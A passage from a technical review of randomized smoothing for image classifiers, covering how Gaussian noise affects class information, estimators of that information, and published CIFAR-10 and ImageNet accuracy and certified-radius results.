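The shape of the training noise seems to matter as well as its level. Nandi and colleagues added Gaussian and uniform noise together, which gives fewer extreme values than a Gaussian with the same standard deviation. At a standard deviation of 0.331, training on the combined noise and smoothing with Gaussian noise at β = 0.25 gave a clean accuracy of 75.2%, compared with 68.0% for purely Gaussian training noise. Neither theory explains this difference. Pal and Sulam use the same family of noise for training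 and smoothing, and leave mixed families to future work.

Another way to avoid choosing a single noise level is to train at many. Hase, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness*, draw a new α between 0 and 1 for each training image so that one base classifier can work across a wide range of β. They need this because a second network sets β separately for each input, and they expect a classifier trained at one fixed α to work well only when β is close to α. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also sets β per input. To train the network that sets β, it certifies each training image at several noise levels and records which level gives the largest radius.

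Pal and Sulam suggest that their results might provide a foundation for such methods. The link is loose, because their theorems compare values of α at a single β shared by all inputs. Still, it is plausible that the best β differs between inputs, because a region's size and surroundings affect how much smoothing it can withstand.

Most practitioners still train on Gaussian noise at the same level they use for certification. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) does this with a language model that looks for attacks in network traffic. Its training set contains two noisy copies and one clean copy of each example, so it is not a pure case of α = β.

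## How can the loss be measured when the data distribution is unknown?

The theories in the previous section assume that the class probabilities are known at every point. Nobody knows these probabilities for photographs, so researchers have to estimate class information from examples. Some estimators guarantee a lower bound, while others can be too high or too low. Fisher information, which sometimes appears alongside these estimates, is a different quantity.

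### Scoring a classifier on noisy copies

The simplest method uses a classifier that gives a probability q to every class. It receives one noisy copy of each test image, and the score is the average of log₂(1/q) for the true class. This score, the cross-entropy, has two parts:

cross-entropy = H(Y | X_σ) + average divergence of q from the true posterior probabilities.

The divergence is never negative, so

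I(Y; X_σ) ≥ H(Y) − cross-entropy.

The bound is exact if the classifier's probabilities are correct, and any error in them lowers it. Overconfidence alone can push it below zero. For the two classes at +1 and −1 with σ = 1, a noisy copy carries 0.486 bits about the class. A classifier whose probabilities are correct for σ = 0.5 still predicts the class from the copy's sign, which is the best possible rule, and is right 84% of the time. But its log-odds are four times too large, so its cross-entropy is 1.03 bits and the bound is −0.03 bits. Dividing the log-odds by four, a correction known as temperature scaling, restores the bound to 0.486 bits.

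Fano's inequality gives a second lower bound on the remaining information, using the classifier's accuracy but not its confidence. With ten balanced classes and 50% accuracy, the entropy of the label given the input is at most 1 + 0.5 log₂ 9 = 2.58 bits, so at least 0.74 of the original 3.32 bits of label information remain. In the two-class example, the accuracy of 84% gives a bound of 0.37 bits for both the calibrated and the overconfident classifier.

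Fano's inequality is loose because it allows for the worst case, in which the mistakes fall evenly on all the wrong classes. Suppose instead that the ten classes form five pairs, such as cat and dog, and that the classifier always finds the right pair but guesses at random within it. Its accuracy is still 50%, but its guesses carry 2.32 bits about the label. The confusion matrix is enough to calculate this figure. Because the classifier computes each guess from the noisy copy, the data processing inequality makes the figure a lower bound on the information the noisy copy carries about the label.

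Both bounds require scores on single noisy copies. In the two-feature example, the vote based on the sign of A was right on every clean input, so putting its accuracy into Fano's inequality would give a full bit, although one noisy copy of A carries only about 0.007 bits.

Published certificates nevertheless contain some evidence about single copies. If the smoothed classifier is right on an image and certifies a radius R, the correct class has a vote share of at least Φ(R/σ). The average share of the correct class over all test images is the base classifier's accuracy on single noisy copies. With at most 100,000 votes per image, R cannot exceed 3.81σ, and because Φ is concave above zero, this gives

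single-copy accuracy ≥ 0.5 × clean accuracy + 0.131 × average certified radius / σ.

The CIFAR-10 results of Nandi and colleagues for equal training and smoothing noise then imply:

| σ | Single-copy accuracy, at least | Class information, at least (of 3.32 bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61% | 1.13 |
| 0.50 | 45% | 0.60 |
| 1.00 | 29% | 0.21 |

This calculation assumes that every image counted as correct had a vote share above one half. The true values are probably much higher, since the bounds from the concavity step and Fano's inequality are both loose. Anyone who has the networks can measure the accuracy and cross-entropy directly.

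### When surviving information looks lost

All these bounds depend on the classifier as well as the noise, so a low value may only mean that the classifier uses little of the information that remains. A network trained only on clean images would probably give a bound near zero at σ = 0.25, where the table gives a lower bound of 1.13 bits.

*A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints* (Xu et al., 2020) defines usable information relative to a family of models, such as all linear classifiers or all networks of a given architecture. It is the lowest cross-entropy the family can reach without seeing the input, minus the lowest it can reach with the input. If the family includes every possible function, this equals ordinary mutual information. A smaller family never gives more than the mutual information, provided it can reproduce the class frequencies.

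In the earlier example of striped and plain grey images, a clean image carries 1 bit about its class. But the usable information for a linear classifier is zero at every σ, because for every striped image there is an equally common one with the bands reversed. A model that can square pixel differences recovers the whole bit from clean images and part of it from noisy ones.

Processing the input can also increase usable information. For example, a denoiser placed in front of a fixed classifier may increase it, even though no denoiser can add class information. Such an increase proves that the noise had not removed the information the classifier was missing.

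The practical safeguard is to train larger networks, on more data and for longer, and see whether the bound rises. If it does, part of the apparent loss came from the smaller network. A plateau is weaker evidence that the remaining loss is real, because networks can miss information that is present. An encrypted photograph, for example, still contains all the information about its class, but no network of practical size would extract any of it.

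Proving that noise has removed class information requires an upper bound on how much remains. By the convexity of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a noisy image retains at most D²/(2σ²) nats of class information, where D² is the average squared distance between two random clean images. CIFAR-10 images lie roughly 15 to 20 apart, so at σ = 1 the bound exceeds 100 nats. Ten classes can carry only 2.30 nats, so the bound is too loose to establish a loss until σ is about 7.

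The opposite mistake is to make lost information look preserved. This happens when researchers score a network on its own training images, or replace the unknown distribution with the stored examples. *Convergence of Smoothed Empirical Measures with Applications to Entropy Estimation* (2019) analyses the second approach, which blurs the stored examples with the known noise and computes the information from the result. More noise makes estimation easier, because it smooths away the details of the distribution. But the error bound for information about the whole input includes the term

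d ln(1 + signal-to-noise ratio) / (4√n).

For 50,000 images with 3,072 values each and a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, this term alone is 2.4 nats, which is more than the maximum information in a ten-class label (ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats).

Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026), in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, measured how well a noisy 5 by 5 pixel patch identifies the training image it came from. On CIFAR-10 and CelebA, the information rises as the noise falls, then levels off at the logarithm of the number of training images, when the patch identifies one image with near certainty. A whole image reaches that point at much heavier noise than a small patch. At σ = 1, a noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 training image is enough to identify the original among all 50,000, and so its label. The stored-examples method would therefore give the full 3.32 bits,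 regardless of how much a noisy copy of a new image reveals about its label.

### Measuring the gap between two denoisers

Diffusion models can estimate class information without a classifier. Guo and colleagues' relation gives the rate at which class information changes with γ = 1/σ². Adding up the changes from γ = 0, where the noise is infinite and no class information remains, gives

I(Y; X_σ) = ½ ∫ ( mmse without the label − mmse with the label ) dγ nats,

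where the integral runs from γ = 0 to 1/σ².

*MMG* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) builds an estimator on this identity for clean inputs, where the integral runs to infinity. One network is trained to remove noise at many levels, with the label hidden half of the time, so that it learns to denoise both with and without the label. The estimator adds up the difference between the two errors across noise levels, concentrating on those where denoising changes from hard to easy. On 40 synthetic problems with known answers, the best version succeeded on 39, compared with 35 for MINDE, an earlier estimator based on diffusion models. None of the true values exceeded 1.7 nats, close to what ten classes can carry. But the problems had at most dozens of coordinates, far fewer than the thousands in an image.

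The estimate can be too high or too low. Kong, Brekelmans and Ver Steeg (2023) point out in *Information-Theoretic Diffusion* that an imperfect denoiser always has a larger error than the best possible one. Excess error without the label widens the gap and raises the estimate, while excess error with the label does the opposite. They also found that some published denoisers did worse at some noise levels than a simple formula that treats images as Gaussian.

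A small gap between two large errors is also hard to measure precisely. An alternative is to average the squared distance between the two denoised images, which equals the gap when both denoisers are perfect. This estimate cannot be negative and varies less from sample to sample. Kong and colleagues used it to distinguish an image's true caption from scrambled ones. On captions about relations between objects, it was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for a score based on raw denoising error.

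With imperfect denoisers, however, the squared distance can also be too high or too low. It grows if the two outputs contain different mistakes and shrinks if the network smooths over real differences between them. Yu and colleagues observed the shrinkage on problems with 10 to 15 nats of information, where this version of their estimator was consistently too low. On images, the growth from mistakes seems to be the larger effect.

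### What diffusion models found on images

*On the Separability of Information in Diffusion Models* applies the squared-distance method to three image collections. It also reports the total information the network supplies when it turns Gaussian noise into images. Tiny ImageNet contains 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes.

| Images | Total supplied by the network (nats) | Estimated class information (nats) | Most that the labels can carry (nats) |
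|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2,018 | 4.1 | 2.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7,776 | 7.5 | 2.30 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 29,586 | 9.3 | 5.30 |

All three class estimates are impossibly high, since an image cannot carry more information about its label than the label's entropy. (For 200 classes the paper prints this limit as 5.928; the correct value is 5.298.) The paper attributes the excess to imperfect learning and uses the figures only for their order of magnitude. On CIFAR-10 the excess is 5.2 nats, which is less than 0.1% of the total but more than twice the maximum possible class information. An estimator with errors this large cannot show whether noise has removed one bit or two.

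The order of magnitude still shows that class information is a small share of the total, at most 0.11% for MNIST, 0.03% for CIFAR-10 and 0.02% for Tiny ImageNet. These percentages shrink as the calculation includes weaker noise, because the total keeps growing and class information does not. But most of the information the network supplies is clearly used to restore fine detail.

Fine detail disappears first because most of the variation in a natural image is in broad shapes and gradual changes, and little of it is in fine texture. Gaussian noise is equally strong at every scale, so it hides the texture while the broad shapes remain visible.

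The same study trained autoencoders on MNIST and CIFAR-10 to find out whether the lost detail distinguishes classes. An encoder compresses each image into two short codes, and a diffusion model uses them to rebuild the image from noise. One code is available only at low noise, where the model restores fine detail, and the other only at high noise. The encoder never receives the label, so any class information in a code is there because it helps to rebuild the image. The study then varied the noise level at which the model switches between the codes and estimated how much each code revealed about the class at each setting.

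When the switch came a tenth of the way through the noising process, the fine-detail code was almost independent of the label. Its points formed no class clusters in a two-dimensional plot, whereas the high-noise code's points did. Moving the switch to higher noise shifted class information into the fine-detail code, which then also covered medium-sized features. The switch at one tenth corresponds to σ ≈ 0.15 under the paper's noise schedule, assuming the model scaled pixel values from −1 to 1, as diffusion models usually do.

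Light noise therefore appears to remove mostly detail that the classes share. However, the measurement is too coarse to rule out a small loss of class information, because a code can omit class information that the image contains. If even 0.2 of the 3.32 bits are lost, the Bayes error can be as high as 10%.

Two related studies trace when particular distinctions appear as a diffusion model removes noise. Both start at heavy noise with even odds between two alternatives. At each denoising step, they compare how well two versions of the model predicted the next, slightly cleaner image, such as one version given the class label and one without it. The odds shift toward the version that predicted better. The entropy of these odds, averaged over many runs, estimates the remaining uncertainty between the two alternatives.

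On CIFAR-10, *Measuring Semantic Information Production in Generative Diffusion Models* compares deer with aeroplanes, birds, cats, cars and everything else. Most of the information that distinguishes the classes appears at intermediate noise levels, and almost none at the lowest. The model distinguishes deer from cars at higher noise levels than in the other comparisons, presumably because deer and cars share little structure.

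Handke and colleagues extended the method to ImageNet, comparing each class with all the rest. Most classes have a single peak near a common noise level, but tiger sharks stand out at much heavier noise than paintbrushes. They also gave the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion the prompt "a wooden chair" with small additions. The model fixed blue walls or a black-and-white style while the noise was heavy, and a cat or a window later, at lighter noise. This order fits the rule that large, uniform differences survive the most noise.

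Each curve measures the information about whether an image belongs to one particular class, not the information about all classes together. For one class out of a thousand, this two-way distinction has an entropy of only 0.011 bits, which is too little to measure well, so Handke and colleagues artificially set the odds to 50:50. The maximum for each curve is therefore 1 bit. Both of their generators also add noise to a compressed code of the image instead of its pixels, so their noise levels do not translate into σ.

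### Sensitivity is not class information

Fisher information, the measure of sensitivity that Pensia and colleagues use, is easier to calculate. For one noisy copy it equals d/σ², which does not depend on the labels, so randomly shuffling the labels would destroy all the class information without changing the Fisher information. Pensia and colleagues therefore use it as a penalty alongside class information in their training objective. They also bound how much a feature with low Fisher information can reveal about the input, but this bound depends on unknown properties of the image distribution.

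It can also mislead as a measure of robustness. For a two-class classifier that returns class 1 with probability p, computed from the input with weights w, Fisher information is

‖w‖² p(1 − p).

At an input where p = 0.9, the Fisher information is 0.09‖w‖². Doubling all the weights raises p to 0.988 and lowers the Fisher information to 0.048‖w‖², where w is the original weight vector. The classifier now seems about half as sensitive at that input, but the boundary has not moved, so an attacker needs the same change to cross it.

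### Data with a known answer

Researchers can calculate the Bayes error if they generate the data from a model whose density they know. For clean images, they can use a normalizing flow, a generative model that turns Gaussian noise into images through reversible steps and so assigns an exact density to every image. Bayes' rule then gives the best guess of each generated image's class, and the share of wrong guesses estimates the Bayes error.

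Smoothing adds a difficulty, because the density of a noisy copy is an average over all the clean images that could lie behind it, and a flow has no formula for that average. A mixture of Gaussians does: added noise simply increases the variance of every component by σ². In the simplest case, two equally common Gaussian classes have the same spread, with variance λᵢ in direction i, and their centres differ by δᵢ in that direction. The Bayes error is then

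Φ( −½ √( Σ δᵢ² / (λᵢ + σ²) ) ).

The result is exact for the generated data, but it may be too high or too low for real photographs. Generated dog breeds are harder to tell apart than real ones if the model blurs the fur that distinguishes them, and easier if it makes each breed look unnaturally uniform. Generated data are most useful for testing the other estimators. The limit for a network trained on noisy generated images is known, so the network's distance from it measures how much of the information left after the noise is added the network misses.

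*Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) builds a test from real images for which the true mutual information can be calculated. It pairs different images of the same class, so the two images systematically share only their class. With ten classes, the true mutual information is about 3.3 bits, provided that the class can be identified from every image. That condition is doubtful in the paper's noisy MNIST set, which overlays one digit in each pair with a patterned background of random strength. The test does not use Gaussian noise of a fixed σ, but it could show whether an estimator works on images with thousands of pixels before anyone applies it to smoothing.

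### The missing curve for smoothed classifiers

No published study appears to plot class information against σ for the networks used in randomized smoothing. The closest results are Hunt and colleagues' curve, which concerns training images rather than classes, and Handke and colleagues' two-way curves.

Existing tools are enough to run the experiment on CIFAR-10 at about eight noise levels between σ = 0 and 1. At each level, researchers would train classifiers of several sizes, adding new noise each time an image is used, and calibrate their confidence on held-out images. They would then estimate a lower bound on the class information by subtracting the cross-entropy on single noisy copies of the test images from H(Y). If the cross-entropy varies by about 1 bit from image to image, 10,000 test images give a sampling error of 0.01 bits. Class information cannot rise with noise, so the best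 bound at one level also holds at every level with less noise.

A diffusion model that works directly on pixels would give a second curve, with the denoising gap summed only up to 1/σ². This limit excludes the weakest noise, where fine detail dominates and small denoising errors affect the sum most. The curve must stay below 3.32 bits, which the existing CIFAR-10 estimate does not. It should also fall by about as much as the classifiers' curve between any two noise levels. Testing both methods on generated images with a known Bayes error would show how accurate each one is.

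The same networks would then classify each input by voting over its noisy copies. This would give a class-information estimate, an accuracy on single copies and an accuracy after voting for each σ. Suppose the standard network gives a lower bound of 1.5 bits at σ = 0.5, while larger networks reach 2.5. At least one bit of the apparent loss then comes from the standard network rather than the noise. If networks of all sizes and the denoisers agree on 1.5 bits, the noise is the more likely cause.

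Separate curves for pairs of classes would also be useful. Cats and dogs could become almost indistinguishable while the average over ten classes falls by only a few tenths of a bit, because separating them takes one bit per image and they make up only a fifth of the data.

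## How much accuracy is lost on real images as the noise grows?

Nobody has plotted class information against σ for smoothed classifiers, but researchers have often measured accuracy at the usual noise levels. Most papers compare their results with those of Cohen and colleagues, who trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 and certified all 10,000 test images. On ImageNet they used a 50-layer network and certified only 500 images, because each one took 110 seconds. They always trained and smoothed with the same σ.

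| Images | σ | Clean accuracy | Certified at radius 0.5 | At radius 1.0 | At radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 83% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 77% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 66% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 47% | 34% | 22% | 14% |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% |

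The zeros come from the cap near 3.8σ on what 100,000 votes can certify. On ImageNet, σ = 1.00 also certifies 19% of images at radius 2 and 12% at radius 3. (A summary table in the paper credits the 19% to σ = 0.50, where the cap is 1.91.)

Mohapatra and colleagues tested Cohen and colleagues' networks without any noise and found a median class accuracy of 91% on CIFAR-10 and 78% on ImageNet. In a rough comparison with these medians, accuracy at σ = 0.25 is 14 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 and 11 points lower on ImageNet. At σ = 1.00, it is 44 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 34 points lower on ImageNet.

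ImageNet's smaller loss is less impressive because its images are larger, which makes the noise easier to average out. Averaging blocks of 7 by 7 pixels would turn a 224-by-224 image into a 32-by-32 one and divide the noise by seven, so σ = 1.00 on ImageNet corresponds to about 0.14 at CIFAR-10's size. CIFAR-10 classifiers lose only about 8 points at σ = 0.12. Telling apart ImageNet's thousand classes, which include many breeds of dog, evidently depends on smaller differences than telling apart CIFAR-10's ten, although the networks may also use the noisy pixels poorly.

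The clean accuracies in the table count the certification procedure's abstentions as errors, so they slightly understate how often the smoothed classifier is right. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, the certification accuracy was 67%, while Cohen and colleagues' prediction routine was right on 69% of images with 10,000 noisy copies of each and on 65% with 100.

### The same settings in 2025 and 2026

More recent papers report similar clean accuracies for standard smoothing:

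| Source | CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.50 | σ = 1.00 | ImageNet, σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.50 | σ = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 77% | 66% | 47% | 67% | 57% | 44% |
| *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2025) | 81.3% | 68.7% | 51.5% | 66.7% | 57.2% | 43.6% |
| Lin and colleagues (2026) | – | 63.4% | – | – | 56.5% | – |

The 2025 paper's CIFAR-10 networks are 3 to 5 points more accurate than those of 2019, probably because they train on four noisy copies of each image at every step. So at least that much of the original loss was avoidable at the same σ. (For σ = 0.50, another table in the paper gives 65.7% instead of 68.7%.) The paper's ImageNet figures barely differ from the 2019 ones, presumably because it reuses released networks where they exist. Lin and colleagues used a different kind of network, a vision transformer, on ImageNet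 and got almost the same accuracy.

Certified accuracy has changed just as little. At σ = 0.50 and radius 1.0, the CIFAR-10 results are 22%, 23.7% and 21.8%.

Lin and colleagues also report 85.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.50 for their own method, using a network trained without noise. The method approximates the network around the clean image by a linear function, then calculates how noise would spread the outputs. It does not count votes on noisy copies, so this figure does not belong in the comparison. When Lin and colleagues counted real votes from a network trained without noise, accuracy was 8.4%. Cohen and colleagues' theorem needs the real vote share, which the linear approximation evidently does not provide at σ = 0.50.

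### Networks trained only on clean images

Mohapatra and colleagues also smoothed networks trained only on clean images. At σ = 0.25, at least eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes had 0% accuracy, and the best class had 72%. At σ = 0.50, at least eight classes again had 0% accuracy and one had 98%, presumably because the network assigned nearly every noisy image to that class. The median class accuracy on ImageNet fell from 78% to 10% at σ = 0.25 and to 0% at σ = 0.50.

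Mohapatra and colleagues conclude that smoothing biases predictions even when the network is trained without noise. But as with Głuch and Urbanke's two discs, the vote depends on how the network labels a region where it had no training data. The result shows how a network treats unfamiliar inputs and gives little evidence about the shape of the classes.

Lin and colleagues compared training with and without noise, using σ = 0.50 and 100,000 votes in both cases. Training with noise raised clean accuracy from 8.4% to 63.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 0.4% to 56.5% on ImageNet. Only the training differed, so the gain of about 55 points must come from it. The noise-trained networks could not have classified these additional images correctly if the noise had removed the information about their classes.

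On CIFAR-10, the clean-trained network loses 83 points, about two thirds of them because it was not trained on noise. Imperfect training accounts for some of the remaining 28 points, since the 2025 network reaches 68.7% at the same σ. Clean accuracy alone is not enough to determine what caused the rest.

### How many noisy images does a network need?

A network needs surprisingly few noisy training examples to become mostly familiar with noise. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) trained an 18-layer network on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and varied the share of noisy images from 0% to 100%. They used Gaussian noise with σ of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and repeated each setting ten times. They tested the network on single images, without a vote over noisy copies.

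Adding noise to 10% of the training images (4,500 images) produced most of the improvement on noisy test images, and even 5% helped substantially. On clean test images, accuracy stayed fairly stable when the training noise was σ = 0.1. At σ = 0.3 and 0.5, it fell as the share of noisy training images grew, perhaps because clean images became rarer in training. A smoothed classifier largely avoids this problem because its base classifier only receives noisy copies of each image.

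The study also tested salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. When this noise affected 20% of the pixels, a network trained on clean images got about 25% of the test images right. With 10 to 20% noisy images in training, it reached about 91%, close to the 93% of an ordinary network on clean images. Almost all of the drop to 25% therefore came from the network's unfamiliarity with the noise, since the intact four fifths of the pixels still showed what was in the picture.

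Training with Gaussian noise, which changes every pixel, still helped at σ = 0.5, but accuracy on noisy images stayed lower than at the two weaker levels. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues suggest that such strong noise may regularise the network too much. However, they tested each network at the noise level it was trained on, so the test images at σ = 0.5 were also harder to classify. Accuracy would also be lower if the stronger noise had removed class information from the images.

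### Attacks and random labels

Gao and colleagues supplemented their theory of a critical training noise with experiments on the image datasets MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. They compared networks trained with and without noise, classified each image by a vote over 10,000 noisy copies, and attacked the smoothed classifiers with a search designed for them.

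Clean accuracy fell with σ on all four. Without noise in training, it collapsed at a much lower σ. Accuracy under attack first rose with σ, as smoothing began to protect the classifier, and then fell. It had to fall eventually because it can't exceed clean accuracy. These noise levels may not match those elsewhere, because Gao and colleagues divided pixel values by their standard deviation, about 0.2 for CIFAR-10. If they added the noise after this step, their σ = 1 is about 0.2 on the usual pixel scale.

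They also found that networks trained on noise but used without a vote resisted attacks about as well as smoothed ones, especially at low noise. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' remark that training on noise alone had failed as a defence. However, the two kinds of classifier faced different attacks, so the comparison between them is not quite fair.

As σ increased, the gap between training and test accuracy shrank. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reduction in estimation error, and it fits the idea that noise makes memorising harder. But both accuracies fell, so the smaller gap did not mean better results on new images.

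The same thing happened when Gao and colleagues gave every MNIST training and test image a random digit as its label, an experiment they repeated 30 times. Without noise, the network memorised all the training labels and scored the 10% expected by chance on the test images. With noise, training accuracy fell steadily as σ rose, and voting lowered it further. Test accuracy stayed at 10%, so the gap between training and test accuracy narrowed only because the network fitted its training data less well.

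The experiment shows that noise makes arbitrary labels harder to learn, but not at what noise level learning them becomes impossible. Gao and colleagues take the result as confirmation of their theorem that heavy training noise makes some labelings impossible to learn. But the theorem concerns the best possible rule for a given training set, which the networks may not have found. Every network trained for 200 passes through the data, and those trained on noise still had a higher loss. Memorising 60,000 arbitrary labels takes much longer when each image looks different on every pass. Real digits share a shape with others of their class, so their labels are much easier to fit under noise.

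### From σ = 0.12 to σ = 3

Mohapatra and colleagues tested the widest range of noise levels on CIFAR-10, again using the same σ in training and smoothing. They report the accuracy of the worst and best classes, and the average certified radius both with misclassified images counted as zero and with them left out. The overall accuracy in the table, which is the share of images classified correctly, is the first average divided by the second.

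| σ | Worst class | Best class | Overall accuracy (calculated) | Mean certified radius | Mean radius, correct images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 82% | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 75% | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 64% | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 47% | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| 1.50 | 9.8% | 61.2% | 35% | 0.44 | 1.25 |
| 2.00 | 5.4% | 53.2% | 27% | 0.38 | 1.40 |
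| 3.00 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 18% | 0.32 | 1.80 |

The calculated accuracies are within about two percentage points of Cohen and colleagues' results at the four noise levels both groups tested. Even at σ = 3.00, where the noise's standard deviation is three times the full range from black to white, accuracy is still above the 10% expected from guessing.

Between the first row and the last, σ grows 25-fold but the mean radius of correctly classified images grows only about fivefold. In units of σ, it shrinks from 2.8 to 0.6. A radius of 2.8σ requires a vote share of about 99.8%, while 0.6σ requires only 73%. The radius therefore grows because the formula multiplies by σ, even though the votes become much less decisive. The mean radius over all images peaks at σ = 0.50 because, above that level, the growing radii no longer make up for the images the classifier gets wrong.

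### The classes that lose most

The gap between the best and worst classes grows from 26 points at σ = 0.12 to 52 at σ = 1.00. It then narrows to 40 at σ = 3.00, where the best class has also become much worse. Mohapatra and colleagues name the classes at two of these levels. At σ = 0.12, accuracy was 67% for cats and 92% for automobiles, and at σ = 1.00 it was 22% for cats and 68% for ships. (These figures differ slightly from the table, which averages several runs.)

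Cats are already the hardest class without noise, and noise makes this weakness much worse. In Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues' ordinary network, accuracy on clean images was 84% for cats, 89% for dogs, 90% for birds and at least 94% for every other class. Ships may do well because many photographs show them against water and sky, and large areas of colour survive heavy noise. Cats and dogs differ in smaller details, which noise hides sooner.

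Mohapatra and colleagues explain the disparity by the shrinking of decision regions, but it could also arise because noise hides the features that distinguish the classes. Suppose noisy cats and noisy dogs looked exactly alike, and the base classifier slightly favored dogs. The smoothed classifier's vote would then get every dog right and every cat wrong, although neither class had lost more information than the other. At σ = 3.00, accuracy on the worst class is 1.2%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. Both explanations predict this. To separate them, researchers could check whether the base classifier still assigns a higher cat probability to noisy cats than to noisy dogs. If it does, some of the information survives the noise but is discarded in the final decision.

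Certified accuracy is even more uneven. *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* measures it on 500 CIFAR-10 test images, 50 from each class. The paper starts with Cohen and colleagues' networks and trains them for ten more passes with its eigenvalue penalty. The results at σ = 0.50 are:

| Radius | All classes, before | Worst class, before | All classes, after | Worst class, after |
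|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 59.4% | 36% | 59.8% | 42% |
| 0.25 | 54.6% | 26% | 54.6% | 34% |
| 0.50 | 41.4% | 14% | 41.2% | 20% |
| 1.00 | 23.4% | 2% | 23.6% | 4% |

At radius 1.00, the standard classifier certifies almost a quarter of all images but only one of the 50 in its worst class. The penalty improves results for the worst class at every radius and barely changes the overall results, as it does at the two lower noise levels in the study. This suggests that the network could classify some of these images under noise all along.

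The improvements are small. Each result comes from 50 images, so one image changes it by two percentage points. The gain at radius 1.00 is a single image, and the largest gain in the table is four images. The lowest of the ten results also tends to be lower than the true accuracy of the worst class. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the same study reports a clean accuracy of 64.8% overall and 26% for the worst class. At radius 0.15 the figures are 37.2% and 2%, and the penalty raises the worst-class figure to 4%.

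### What the average certified radius hides

Many papers summarise a smoothed classifier by its average certified radius. In the CIFAR-10 sweep, this average barely changes between σ = 0.50 and σ = 1.00, although overall accuracy falls from 64% to 47% and the worst class loses half its accuracy. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* reports that the average on ImageNet rises from 0.476 at σ = 0.25 to 0.733 at σ = 0.50 and 0.875 at σ = 1.00, while clean accuracy falls from 66.7% to 43.6%.

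This happens because the radius, σ Φ⁻¹(p), grows ever faster as the vote share p approaches 1. Just above one half, an extra percentage point adds 0.025σ to the radius. Near the cap for 100,000 votes, the radius grows about 1,400 times as fast. Raising the correct class's share from 99% to 99.9% adds as much to the average as raising it from nothing to 78%, while raising it from 10% to 45% adds nothing because the image still counts as zero.

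The paper illustrates the problem with two classifiers on two equally common classes at σ = 1. One always returns the same class, so it is wrong on half of the inputs. The other is right on every input, with 90% of the vote. Their average certified radii depend on the number of votes:

| Votes per input | Always the same class | Right on every input |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
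| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.26 |

The last row follows from the cap and the confidence bound described earlier. With the usual number of votes, the classifier that ignores its input has a much higher average than the other classifier, whose average cannot exceed 1.28 however many votes are used.

Real training methods show a milder version of the same effect. The paper compares several of them on CIFAR-10, including the adversarial training of Salman and colleagues and CAT-RS, a method that treats easy and hard images differently. At σ = 0.50 it finds:

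| Training | Average certified radius | Clean accuracy | Certified at radius 0.5 | At radius 1.0 | At radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise only | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| Salman and colleagues | 0.684 | 65.3% | 49.9% | 33.7% | 19.5% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| The paper's own method | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

After a warm-up period, the paper's own method deliberately removes hard images from training, meaning those on which the network gets too few votes right. It then presents the images with large certified radii more often, and searches for noise that still makes the network misclassify them. On CIFAR-10, this method achieved a higher average certified radius than every other method in the comparison, but its clean accuracy was 9 points lower than that of ordinary noise training.

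σ is 0.50 in every row, so the noise level cannot explain these 9 points. They come from training that favours wide margins on easy images over correct answers on hard ones. But the paper's method does better at large radii. At radius 1.0, it certifies 38.9% of images, compared with 23.7% for ordinary noise training, so anyone who needs protection at that distance would reasonably prefer it.

The effect of removing hard images on accuracy depends on the noise level. At σ = 0.25, this step alone barely changed clean accuracy, from 81.3% to 81.2%, and raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 50.0% to 53.7%. The network would probably have misclassified most such images anyway. But at σ = 1.00, the same step lowered clean accuracy from 51.5% to 46.8%.

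The choice of metric has influenced which methods researchers consider successful. The paper surveyed work at major conferences from 2020 to 2024 and found ten papers that adapted the network or its training and claimed the best results. Seven based the claim on the average certified radius alone, although their results did not improve at every radius.

The paper suggests two replacements. If the number of votes and the confidence level are fixed, it suggests reporting the best certified accuracy that any σ achieves at each radius. For ordinary noise training on CIFAR-10, this gives 81.3% at radius 0, 50.0% at 0.5, 23.8% at 1.0 and 6.0% at 2.0. The first two figures come from σ = 0.25 and the others from σ = 1.00. If the number of votes varies, the paper suggests publishing the distribution of vote shares over the test images. One classifier is better than another if, for every threshold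 from one half to 1, it has more images with vote shares above that threshold.

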